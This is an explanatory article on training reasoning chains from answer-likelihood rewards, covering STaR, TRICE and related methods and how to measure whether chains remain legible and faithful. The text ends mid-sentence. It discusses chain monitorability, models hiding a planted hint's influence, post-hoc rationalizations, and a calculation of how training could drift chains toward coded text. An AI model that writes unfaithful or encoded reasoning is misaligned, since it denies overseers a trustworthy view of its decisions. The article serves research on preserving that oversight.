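# Answer-Likelihood Training and Whether Reasoning Chains Stay Readable and Faithful

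## The training objective, and what makes a reasoning chain legible or faithful

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to each possible next token. Many models write out a series of steps, called a reasoning chain or chain of thought, before they answer a question. The chain often makes the answer more accurate, and it gives people something to inspect. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) describe reading chains for signs that a model intends to misbehave as an opportunity for AI safety, and warn that changes in training practice could remove it.

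Written-out reasoning is rare in training data, but questions with known answers are plentiful, so developers let the model write its own chains and reward it according to the answer that follows. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and those that earn higher rewards become more probable. The reward depends on the chain only through the chain's effect on the answer, so this training does not guarantee that a person can read the chain or that it shows how the model reached its answer.

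### Question, chain and answer

Suppose the question, x, is how much change Ana gets from a 20-dollar note when she buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each. The reference answer, y, is 8. One possible chain, z, is "4 pens cost 12 dollars, and 20 − 12 = 8". The model writes z with probability p(z|x) and then gives y with probability p(y|x,z). The training data contain x and y but not z, so z is a latent variable, meaning a variable in the probability model that is not observed in the data.

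Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, state the aim of training as a high marginal likelihood, averaged over all the questions. For a single question it is

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log\sum_{z}p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

The training objective is the logarithm of the model's overall probability of answering correctly. To compute that probability, one would multiply the chance of writing each possible chain by the chance that the right answer follows it, then add up the products. The logarithm puts the result on the scale that developers already use when they first train a model to predict text.

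Suppose the model can write only two chains for the pen question, each with probability 0.5. Chain A is the muddled "20 + 12 = 32", after which the model answers 8 with probability 0.01. Chain B is the correct but unfinished "4 pens cost 12 dollars", after which it answers 8 with probability 0.5. The total probability of answering 8 is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.255, and its natural logarithm is −1.37.

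A real model has too many possible chains to sum over them all, so training methods use samples. Phan and colleagues try to sample from the posterior over chains, which is the distribution of chains given the correct answer. Most later methods sample chains from the current model and give each one a reward.

### The family of rewards

The simplest choice is the outcome reward. The model writes a chain and then an answer, and a checking program gives 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Such a program is easy to write for school mathematics but hard for law or medicine.

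In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced VeriFree, a method that needs no checker. It replaces the model's own answer with the reference answer after the chain, and uses the probability of that reference answer, p(y|x,z), as the reward. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which followed soon afterwards, uses the mean probability of the answer's tokens. The usual measure, the product of the token probabilities, is very sensitive to one unexpected word. In the paper's example, a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large, but moves the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR also subtracts the score the answer gets with no chain and clips the result to between 0 and 1, so that the reward reflects only the improvement the chain brings.

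The log-probability reward is log p(y|x,z). *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the alternatives on short mathematical answers and long free-form ones. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) builds a newer method on the same quantity.

The average log-probability reward falls short of the marginal likelihood, because the average of several logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). For the two pen chains the average of the logarithms is −2.65, against −1.37 for the logarithm of the average. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, narrowed this gap with JEPO, a method that scores a group of G chains together:

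$$R(z_1,\dots,z_G)=\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}p(y\mid x,z_i)$$

A group's expected score gets closer to the marginal likelihood as the group gets larger. To distinguish between the chains in a group, JEPO takes the group's score and, for each chain, subtracts the score the group would have had without it.

For the two pen chains, with an answer one token long, the rewards come out as follows.

| Reward | Chain A, answer probability 0.01 | Chain B, answer probability 0.5 |
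|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 1 in one try out of 100, otherwise 0 | 1 in half of all tries, otherwise 0 |
| Probability of the answer (VeriFree) | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Average token probability (RLPR, before subtraction) | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Log-probability | −4.61 | −0.69 |
| JEPO, A and B as one group | −1.37 | −1.37 |
| JEPO after subtraction | −0.67 | 3.24 |

RLPR and VeriFree give the same scores here only because the answer is a single token. If the answer were "8 dollars", and the model assigned "dollars" a probability of 1 after "8", chain A would score 0.01 under VeriFree and 0.505 under RLPR.

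The logarithm matters most when the answer's probability is low. If the answer's probability after chain A fell from 0.01 to 0.0001, the probability reward would drop by less than 0.01, while the log-probability reward would drop by 4.6. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that plain probability rewards a 1% chance of the right answer barely more than no chance. The choice of reward matters especially for long answers, because the probability of reproducing a whole paragraph word for word is close to zero after any chain. The log-probability reward still gives a usable signal for such answers, though in their experiments it also shortened the chain.

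### Why outcome-reward training is relevant evidence

Developers have trained many well-known reasoning models on outcome rewards and few on the probability of a reference answer. Results from one kind of training bear on the other because the two rewards have the same expected value. Fix a chain z and let the model sample an answer a. The expected outcome reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathbf{1}\{a=y\}\big]=\sum_{a}p(a\mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}\{a=y\}=p(y\mid x,z)$$

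The indicator 1{a = y} is 1 when the sampled answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, so only the reference answer's term remains in the sum, and that term is the VeriFree reward. For example, outcome rewards give chain B either 1 or 0 with equal probability, while VeriFree gives it 0.5 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that removing this randomness can only reduce the noise in the training signal. The average signal for the chain stays the same.

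The proof holds only if there is a single correct answer string. If the reference is 8/5 and the model is more likely to write 1.6, a good checker gives full credit while VeriFree gives very little. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on noisy rewards, confirms the equivalence under this condition and adds that probability rewards give too little credit to correct paraphrases.

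Log-probability rewards are less closely linked to outcome rewards. Tang and colleagues show that, with exact matching, the policy that maximizes the expected outcome reward also maximizes the marginal log-likelihood, since a logarithm rises whenever its argument does. But training reaches that optimum differently, because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, which gives far more weight to questions the model almost always gets wrong. Findings from outcome-reward training therefore apply directly to VeriFree, but only with some caution to log-probability rewards.

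### What each training step changes

Training moves the model's parameters, θ, a small step in the direction that raises the expected reward. For the log-probability reward the parameters enter twice, once in the probability of writing the chain and once in the probability of the answer after it. The product rule of calculus therefore gives two terms, which Tang and colleagues write as

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(y\mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log p(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log p(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

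The chain term, on the left of the plus sign, makes useful chains more probable. Since log-probabilities are never positive, implementations first subtract the average score of the other chains sampled for the same question. If the sample is A and B, B's score becomes +3.91 and A's becomes −3.91, so the step makes the whole of chain B more probable and the whole of chain A less probable. Piao and Park note that many methods give every token in a response the same credit, whatever it contributed. If chain B contained an odd phrase next to the multiplication, that phrase would become more probable too.

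The answer term, on the right, is ordinary supervised learning. It makes the reference answer more probable after whatever chain the model has written. After chain A, which ends in 32, it still trains the model to answer 8. Zhou and colleagues give a similar case, in which a chain arrives at 7 apples when the correct answer is 6, and suggest that training the model to say 6 at that point reinforces a mismatch between reasoning and answer. They offer this as a hypothesis for why log-probability methods had done worse than outcome rewards in earlier comparisons. VeriFree multiplies the answer term by p(y|x,z), which gives it a weight of 0.01 after chain A and 0.5 after chain B. Tang and colleagues set the weight separately and found that values between 0 and 0.01 worked for short mathematical answers, while long answers needed about 1.

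Neither term scores the chain's wording or honesty. Suppose someone replaced chain B with a string of private abbreviations, and the model still gave the answer 8 with probability 0.5. The log-probability reward would still be −0.69. Shortcut rationales, which only state the answer or justify one the model had already settled on, can also score as well as a real derivation, or better.

Two things outside the reward hold the language in place. One is the starting model. It learned from human text, its first chains are in ordinary language, and training can reinforce only what the model actually writes. The other is an optional KL penalty, a cost that grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the starting model. For a chain written by the model in training, the cost is on average

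$$\beta\,\log\frac{p_{\theta}(z\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)}$$

where β sets the strength. Tang and colleagues used β = 0.001 and found that it helped to prevent the answer format from collapsing and the model from drifting too far. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used the same value for short answers and no penalty in their main runs on long ones. Zhou and colleagues left it out altogether, citing work in which its removal had made no significant difference. Piao and Park keep a penalty of this type.

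A coefficient of 0.001 makes the penalty a weak constraint. If the trained model is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the starting model to write a given chain, the penalty on that chain is 0.1, which is about how much the log-probability reward rises when the answer's probability improves from 0.45 to 0.5. The penalty also measures only distance from the starting model, so it penalizes an unusual but clear explanation as much as equally improbable gibberish.

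### Legible and faithful chains

A chain is legible if a person can follow it. Emmons and colleagues score this from 0 to 4. A chain gets 0 if it is gibberish or in a different language from the question, 2 if only some parts make sense, and 4 if it is easy to follow throughout. Correctness does not affect the score, so a confused chain that explores wrong paths can still get a 4 if the reader can follow it. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the chain contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. An encoded chain could score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if an expert who decoded it found every step. To check the language model that does the grading, they encoded good chains in ciphers such as Rot13 or rewrote them in an invented language, and the legibility scores fell sharply. Deleting steps lowered the coverage scores but often left legibility high.

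*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a chain as more legible if a weaker language model, given the first part of it, can continue from there and succeed at the task. The paper also measures length, repetition and backtracking, on the view that rambling chains burden any reader.

A reasoning chain is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and argued that researchers had often confused the two. Their example is a system in which one component makes a decision and another, trained on explanations written by humans, writes an explanation for it. The explanation may be convincing but have nothing to do with how the decision was made. They consider plausible but unfaithful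 explanations especially dangerous in a courtroom, where a judge might mistake one for the real reason behind a model's prediction about reoffending.

Suppose the prompt for the pen question includes an answer key with the entry "8", and the model copies the 8 after writing "4 pens cost 12 dollars, and 20 − 12 = 8". This chain is legible but unfaithful, because the model took its answer from the key. Training could also lead the model to write "vq12 rr8" and compute its answer from these marks. If changing the 12 to 14 changes the answer to 6, the chain is faithful, at least by this test, even though an outsider couldn't read it.

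A reader has to judge legibility but cannot judge faithfulness, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg also ask for faithfulness to be graded by degree rather than as a yes or no, because any explanation simplifies the process behind it, and a determined critic will always find some input on which the explanation does not match the process.

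### Causal reliance and sufficiency

No one can yet read a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning, so researchers measure properties that are easier to observe. Causal reliance is how much the model's answer changes when someone cuts, alters or removes the chain. Sufficiency is whether a reader who sees only the chain can work out the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) defines both through conditional independence. Reliance is absent if the model's answer is independent of the chain given the question. Sufficiency is complete if the answer is independent of the question given the chain.

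A chain can be sufficient without the model relying on it, as when a model writes a flawless derivation but takes its answer from somewhere else. A model may also rely heavily on a chain that is too vague or incomplete for anyone else to get the answer from it.

Neither property amounts to faithfulness. A model might do the pen sum internally and then write the same sum down. The chain would then be accurate, even though deleting it would not change the answer. But a reader has little reason to believe a chain that has no influence on the answer.

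### The tests

Truncation and corruption come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023). The researchers used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and collected 100 reasoning chains for each question in eight multiple-choice sets.

The truncation test cuts each chain before the first sentence, then after each sentence in turn, and has the model answer from what is left each time. If the answer is the same however early the cut comes, the rest of the chain did not produce it. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On the easiest of those three, the model scored 96% both with and without a chain, so low reliance there may only mean that the model didn't need to reason in writing.

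Later work replaced the count of changed answers with probabilities. *LIFT* (2025) subtracts the answer's log-probability after the shortened chain from its log-probability after the full one. With natural logarithms, used in both examples here, a cut that lowers the answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.01 scores 3.9. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues cut the chain after every token, compare the answer's probability at each cut with its final value using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions, and average over all the cuts. If the full chain gives the answer a probability of 0.5, a cut that leaves it at 0.01 adds 0.19 to the sum being averaged, and a cut that already gives 0.5 adds nothing.

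These scores are closely related to the training rewards. When the cut comes before the first word, the score in *LIFT* is the log-probability reward minus the same quantity computed with no chain. A chain that simply states the answer can therefore do well on the truncation test, because the model relies on it.

In the corruption test, Lanham and colleagues had a second model add a mistake to one sentence of the chain, then let the original model continue from there. One question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. When the 24% in the chain was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it had plainly used the chain. The question sets ranked in almost the same order as they did under truncation. However, a model that notices and repairs the planted mistake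 keeps its original answer, and the test then scores it as though it had ignored the chain.

Lanham and colleagues ran two other tests relevant to coded reasoning. When they replaced chains with rows of dots, accuracy was no better than with no chain, so extra computing time alone did not explain why chains helped. They also had a model reword the chains, and accuracy stayed similar, which is evidence against the exact phrasing having carried hidden information in the tested model. They treat each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, not as proof that a chain is faithful.

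The planted-hint test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares it to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and checking whether the student admits to it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describe the procedure in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. The model first answers a multiple-choice question normally. The tester then picks one of the other options at random and adds a line to the prompt such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". The test counts only cases where the model switches to C, because there the hint evidently changed the answer, so it can't score a model that ignores the hint. In the cases that count, a chain scores 1 if it mentions the hint and 0 if it doesn't.

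Zaman and Srivastava found that at least 80% of the switched answers came with chains that failed this test, but they argued that a chain may leave out the hint and still report other steps that mattered, because it compresses a very large computation into a few sentences. When they replaced such chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. They also sampled many chains for each question. With the professor's hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, though two other models stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra attempts hardly raised this chance. Their argument gives some reason not to call these chains fabrications, but it is less useful to someone who has a single chain and needs to know what decided the answer.

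The score also depends on the method used to judge whether a chain has mentioned the hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic classifier rated 69.7% of chains as faithful and another rated 82.6% as faithful. Their ratings differed most for hints that relied on the model's tendency to please.

To test sufficiency, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues give the chain to a separate model, once with the question and once without, and record whether the model reaches the same answer both times. They first delete every word-for-word appearance of the answer from the chain, since otherwise a chain could pass just by including "the answer is 8". They call the measure permissive because a chain can pass with steps missing, so a low score is more informative than a high one. Exact-match deletion can also miss an answer stated in other words, such as "twice four" at the end of a chain for the pen question.

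## STaR and TRICE: the chain as a hidden variable

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, showed that a model can learn to reason from its own attempts. The method needs a pretrained model, a set of questions with answers, and about ten worked examples. The model reads the examples, then writes a chain and an answer for every question. The trainers discard each chain that ended in a wrong answer and fine-tune the model on the rest. The improved model then attempts the questions again, and the loop repeats until accuracy levels off. Each round of fine-tuning restarts from the original pretrained model, so only the chains carry over between rounds.

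The filter works as an outcome reward, so the model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, and the loop stalls. For these questions, Zelikman and colleagues added a step they called rationalization, in which they show the model the right answer and prompt it for a chain that leads there. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the word "CORRECT" appears next to "grocery cart". If the new chain ends in the marked answer, it enters the training set with the mark removed, as if the model had produced it without the hint.

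The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, it scored 72.5% with the answer-shown step and 68.8% without it. The same model scored 60.0% when trained to answer directly, and GPT-3, which is 30 times larger, scored 73.0% with direct training. The step helped most in addition, where a single round raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the step raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

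Most of the CommonsenseQA chains were readable. Twenty crowdworkers compared chains for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, and were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's chain higher. They also preferred the trained model's chains to human-written ones, but those were a weak baseline. In one version of their source dataset, "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears more than 400 times as an explanation.

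The chains' wording was less stable when the trainers changed how they sampled. When the prompt left out the worked examples, later chains resembled those examples less and less. Sampling with more randomness was worse. More chains reached the right answer through faulty reasoning and still passed the filter, and the model's written working for sums became meaningless. Accuracy also stagnated, so in this case anyone watching the scores would have noticed a problem.

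### How TRICE samples chains

Phan and colleagues arrived at a similar loop from probability theory. Their method, TRICE, raises the marginal likelihood by following its gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_z w(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z\mid x)$$

The weight w(z) is the posterior probability of chain z given the correct answer, so chains with a higher posterior are reinforced more strongly. The formula has no separate term for the answer because TRICE treats the answer as part of the chain. A short program extracts the answer from the end of the chain, so p(y|x,z) is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

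Nobody can sample from the posterior directly, so TRICE approaches it in steps:

1. The method stores one chain per question in a memory. The first one comes from a guide distribution, usually the same model with a prompt that gives the answer and then asks for the reasoning.
2. In each training step, the current model writes a new chain for each question in a batch, this time without seeing the answer.
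3. If the new chain ends in the right answer, it replaces the stored one. If not, the stored one stays.
4. Training makes the stored chains more probable, skipping any question whose stored chain is still wrong.

The replacement rule is a case of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is too complicated to compute. In its general form, a proposed chain z′ replaces the stored chain z with probability

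$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y\mid x,z')}{p(y\mid x,z)}\right\}$$

When these likelihoods are either 0 or 1, the rule accepts every correct proposal. A question that the model gets right a quarter of the time gets a new chain about every four visits. Chains written with the answer in view are therefore replaced quickly on easy questions but can remain for a long time on hard ones.

A refinement called a control variate lets training use wrong proposals too. If β is the estimated share of proposals that are correct, a correct proposal gets weight 1 − β. After a wrong proposal, training makes the stored chain more likely and, with weight β, the wrong one less likely. The noise in the training signal shrinks to zero as the model approaches perfect accuracy.

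Phan and colleagues tested TRICE in 2023 on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They froze the model's weights and trained only a short sequence of vectors placed in front of the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, no chain | 70.4 | 19.4 |
| Training on human-written chains | not tested | 58.6 |
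| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE without the control variate | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 |
| TRICE, starting from supplied worked examples | 76.7 | 77.7 |

TRICE beat STaR on both. Phan and colleagues suggest that STaR memorized one fixed set of chains and stopped learning from hard questions. By the end, STaR had no valid chain for about a fifth of the GSM8K training questions, while TRICE lacked one for about 1%. But rejection sampling, which draws four chains per question and trains on the correct ones, scored slightly higher on GSM8K than any version of TRICE.

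These scores do not measure the reasoning. Phan and colleagues did not formally grade it, but they did find bad chains that reached right answers. One problem says that Bobbie's surname, minus two letters, is twice as long as Jamie Grey's, and that Samantha's is three letters shorter than Bobbie's. The chain counted five letters for Jamie's surname instead of four, doubled that to 10, forgot to add the two letters back, and subtracted three. The two mistakes cancel out, so the answer, 7, is correct, and TRICE would store this chain and train on it.

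Researchers still use the latent-variable approach. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a second model that sees a correct answer and writes chains for the main model to learn from. A chain counts for more if it leads to the right answer and if the main model could plausibly have written it without seeing that answer. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 55.7%, against 51.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. *RAVR* (2025) and *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) also use chains written with the answer in view. *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) argues that in methods like RAVR the answer leaks into the chains, which then teach the main model to rely on information it won't have when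 working alone.

### What the posterior favours

Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$p(z\mid x,y)=\frac{p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

Here p(z|x) is the prior and p(y|x,z) is the likelihood. For the pen question, the muddled chain A and the unfinished chain B each had a prior of 0.5. Their likelihoods were 0.01 and 0.5, so their posterior probabilities were 0.02 and 0.98.

Dividing the posterior of one chain by that of another removes the denominator:

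$$\frac{p(z_1\mid x,y)}{p(z_2\mid x,y)}=\frac{p(z_1\mid x)}{p(z_2\mid x)}\times\frac{p(y\mid x,z_1)}{p(y\mid x,z_2)}$$

If two chains make the answer equally probable, the last factor is 1 and their relative odds do not change. A model that writes ordinary English 1,000 times as often as some equally useful gibberish before the update will still do so afterward. The exact update therefore shifts the model toward gibberish only if the gibberish makes the answer more probable than the English does.

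The same reasoning extends to averages over all chains. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) proves that chains from the posterior have at least as high an average quality score as chains from the prior, provided that quality and answer likelihood do not correlate negatively under the prior. Put a legibility score S(z) in place of quality and write L(z) for the likelihood, and the change in average legibility is

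$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{posterior}}[S]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{prior}}[S]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(L,S)}{\mathbb{E}[L]}$$

where the covariance and the average on the right are over the prior. An update makes chains more readable on average if the readable ones lead to the right answer more often. That is probably common early in training, when a muddled chain usually reflects muddled reasoning. It makes them less readable if terse, coded or answer-stating chains have the edge.

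A small edge can grow over many updates. Suppose a readable chain has a prior of 0.30 and a likelihood of 0.90, while an unreadable chain, or one that merely states the answer, has a prior of 0.01 and a likelihood of 0.99. The odds start at 30 to 1 in favour of the readable chain. One exact update multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or 10/11, which leaves them at about 27 to 1. If the result then serves as the prior for the next round, and the likelihoods stay fixed, the odds after n rounds are

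$$30\times\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^{n}$$

The odds reach 1 to 1 when n = ln 30 / ln 1.1 ≈ 35.7, so the unreadable chain becomes the more likely of the two in round 36.

A single training run with a weak KL penalty can have the same effect. Let p₀ be the starting model's distribution over chains, and let π be the distribution that training adjusts. With a log-probability reward and a penalty of weight b, training maximizes

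$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[\log p(y\mid x,z)\big]-b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0)=-b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})+\text{constant}$$

$$\text{where}\qquad \pi^{*}(z)\propto p_0(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)^{1/b}$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the best choice of π is π*. This is the ordinary posterior when b = 1, and the distribution that ten rounds of exact updating would give when b = 0.1. The unreadable chain becomes the more probable one when 1/b exceeds 35.7, or b falls below about 0.028.

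| Rounds of exact updating | Equivalent penalty weight b | Odds, readable to unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no training | 30 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 27 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 12 to 1 |
| 36 | 0.028 | 0.97 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 to 460 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 to about 10⁴⁰ |

The last row uses Tang and colleagues' penalty weight for JEPO. Rewarding the plain probability of the answer barely changes the threshold, because the optimum is then proportional to p₀(z|x) exp(p(y|x,z)/b). The unreadable chain then has the highest probability once b is below 0.026.

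These figures describe where training would end up under assumptions that real training only partly meets, most importantly that the likelihoods stay fixed. If an exact update covers the answer as well as the chain, as it does in TRICE, then after one round the model gives the right answer with certainty after either chain. Neither chain has an advantage from then on, so the odds stay at 27 to 1. The compounding calculation fits best when training changes the answer step little, as with the answer-term weights of 0 to 0.01 that Tang and colleagues found best for short mathematical answers.

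The calculation also assumes that training reaches its optimum and samples every chain often enough to detect a difference of 0.09 in likelihood. Training would never sample a particular string of gibberish with a prior of 10⁻³⁰. The prior of 0.01 is more plausible for a whole style of writing, such as dropping the explanatory words, and that style would need a similar advantage in likelihood on many questions to spread.

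Zhou, Liu and colleagues show that reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 also pulls the chain towards the current posterior, with a gradient scaled by the model's accuracy on the question. It therefore pushes chains in the same direction as TRICE, but more weakly on hard questions.

### Shortcut rationales and leaked answers

A chain that only states the answer is the simplest shortcut rationale. Zelikman and colleagues list several kinds of shortcut rationale in their appendix, all with correct final answers. One question asks where people can gain knowledge other than from school or a text. The chain repeats the question's condition and answers "meeting" without giving a reason. In another example, a singer catches his foot on a wire. The chain starts from the premise that the answer must be something that would cause him to stumble, then concludes "stumble".

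This habit helps a model that isn't shown the answer only when the model can already guess it well. The chain "The answer is 8" makes 8 very probable, but a model that can't guess well will often write "The answer is 9" instead and get no reward. Answer-blind training therefore gives some protection against empty chains on hard questions, at least until the model has trained on the same questions often enough to memorize their answers.

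Showing the model the answer removes this protection. In some of the STaR experiments the training data included hints, and the model apparently learned that the hinted option was always right. Asked where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then answered "train station", the hinted option. Phan and colleagues saw something similar with reweighted wake-sleep, an alternative to TRICE that trains the answer-seeing guide along with the model. In some runs the chains shrank to nothing. In others the guide wrote what the ordinary model would have written and added the right answer at the end. One of its chains works out that a house flipper lost $10,000, then gives the profit as $70,000. The guide's text diverged from the ordinary model's by about 0.6 nats (units of information) before the final answer and by 42.5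 nats in the answer itself. On GSM8K, putting the answer in the starting prompt also made TRICE slower and less accurate, so for that dataset they filled the memory without showing the answer.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, tested the answer-shown step on a much stronger model, Qwen3-8B. The model wrote chains for 935 mathematics problems twice, once from the problem alone and once with the answer shown and a request to reach it. The researchers kept only correct chains and trained one copy of the model on each set. The copy trained on answer-blind chains scored 95.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and the other scored 78.9%. On problems from the AIME, a harder contest, the gap was 27.2 points. (The answer-blind copy scored 95.4% on GSM8K, which shows how far models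 have moved on since TRICE.)

When the model was shown the answer, 47.4% of its chains mentioned it in the first fifth of the text, compared with 26.6% of the chains written without seeing it. The trained model also tended to mention its answer early on new problems, where it was not shown one. The prompt's wording mattered more than whether it showed the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but did not ask the model to argue towards it, the loss in accuracy fell to about one point.

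Zelikman and colleagues had found that the same step helped, but the two results are compatible. STaR used it only for failed questions, which supplied 8.5% of the CommonsenseQA training set, and its model was weak enough to have much room to improve. Lee and colleagues also found no loss on multiple-choice questions, where the model selects an option and doesn't have to derive the answer.

### Measuring leakage

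*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure of this problem before STaR. It starts from the idea that a good explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer. The observer, called the simulator, is a second language model. Its accuracy alone would be a poor score, because an explanation can help just by naming the answer, and some answers are easy to guess from the question.

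To deal with this, the simulator predicts each answer three times: from the question and explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. If it succeeds from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. Write sᵢ(x,e) = 1 if the simulator predicts answer i correctly from both texts and 0 otherwise, and sᵢ(x) for the same result from the question alone. The score is then

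$$\mathrm{LAS}=\tfrac12(\mathrm{LAS}_0+\mathrm{LAS}_1),\qquad \mathrm{LAS}_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{group }k}\big(s_i(x,e)-s_i(x)\big)$$

where group 1 holds the leaking explanations, group 0 holds the others, and n is the number in each group. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 20 points, while the other 20 mislead it and lower its accuracy by 10. The plain average gain is 14 points, but LAS is (20 − 10)/2 = 5, because each group counts equally however large it is.

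Adjusting for leakage changes the results considerably. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator predicted one type of model's answers 99.97% of the time when given its explanations. Yet the LAS was only 4.3 points, about the same as for human explanations. For another type of model, the simulator's accuracy was 93.7% but the LAS was −15.8, which means that the explanations made the simulator less accurate after controlling for leakage.

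A good explanation can leak the answer. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations do so about 85% of the time for CommonsenseQA and 97% for SNLI, and a complete derivation normally gives away its result. LAS also does not measure faithfulness. Models that wrote explanations after seeing an answer scored higher than models that wrote them from the question alone, even though seeing an answer first invites justification after the fact. Human ratings are not a safe substitute, because the best predictor of them was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

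Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measure the effect of a visible answer in three ways. They count how many of the answer's distinctive words turn up in the chain, and they check how much more certain each next word becomes when the model can see the answer. Their third measure is the share of the model's uncertainty about the answer that the chain removes:

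$$\frac{\ell(y\mid x,z)-\ell(y\mid x)}{-\ell(y\mid x)}$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the answer, and the result is clipped to between 0 and 1. If the chain raises ℓ from −2 to −0.5, it has removed 75% of the uncertainty. Peng and colleagues read a disproportionately high value as a sign that the chain encodes the answer. But for a given answer, this value rises and falls with the log-probability reward, so training on that reward raises it whether the chain derives the answer or merely encodes it.

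They also tried to fix this by telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end. Fewer of the answer's words then appeared in the chain, but the answer had more influence on the choice of each next word. They attribute this to the model having to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it. Lee and colleagues had more success telling the model to derive the answer before stating it, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. The two studies used different tasks (open-ended requests and mathematics), so they don't settle how far wording alone can fix the problem.

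### Whether likelihood can pick out the faithful chain

A sample from the posterior is a text that would have made the answer probable, but it need not record what caused the answer. With a hinted guide, the model even starts from the answer and writes the text to fit it.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of a sum left out part of its computation. Researchers traced the model's internal computation for 36 + 59 and found that it combined addition features with a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. That explanation would make 95 a very probable answer, so it would score well under the posterior despite the omission.

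Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if different values of it fit the data equally well. The way a model uses its chain is non-identifiable from answer likelihood. Imagine three models that each answer the pen question correctly with probability 0.9:

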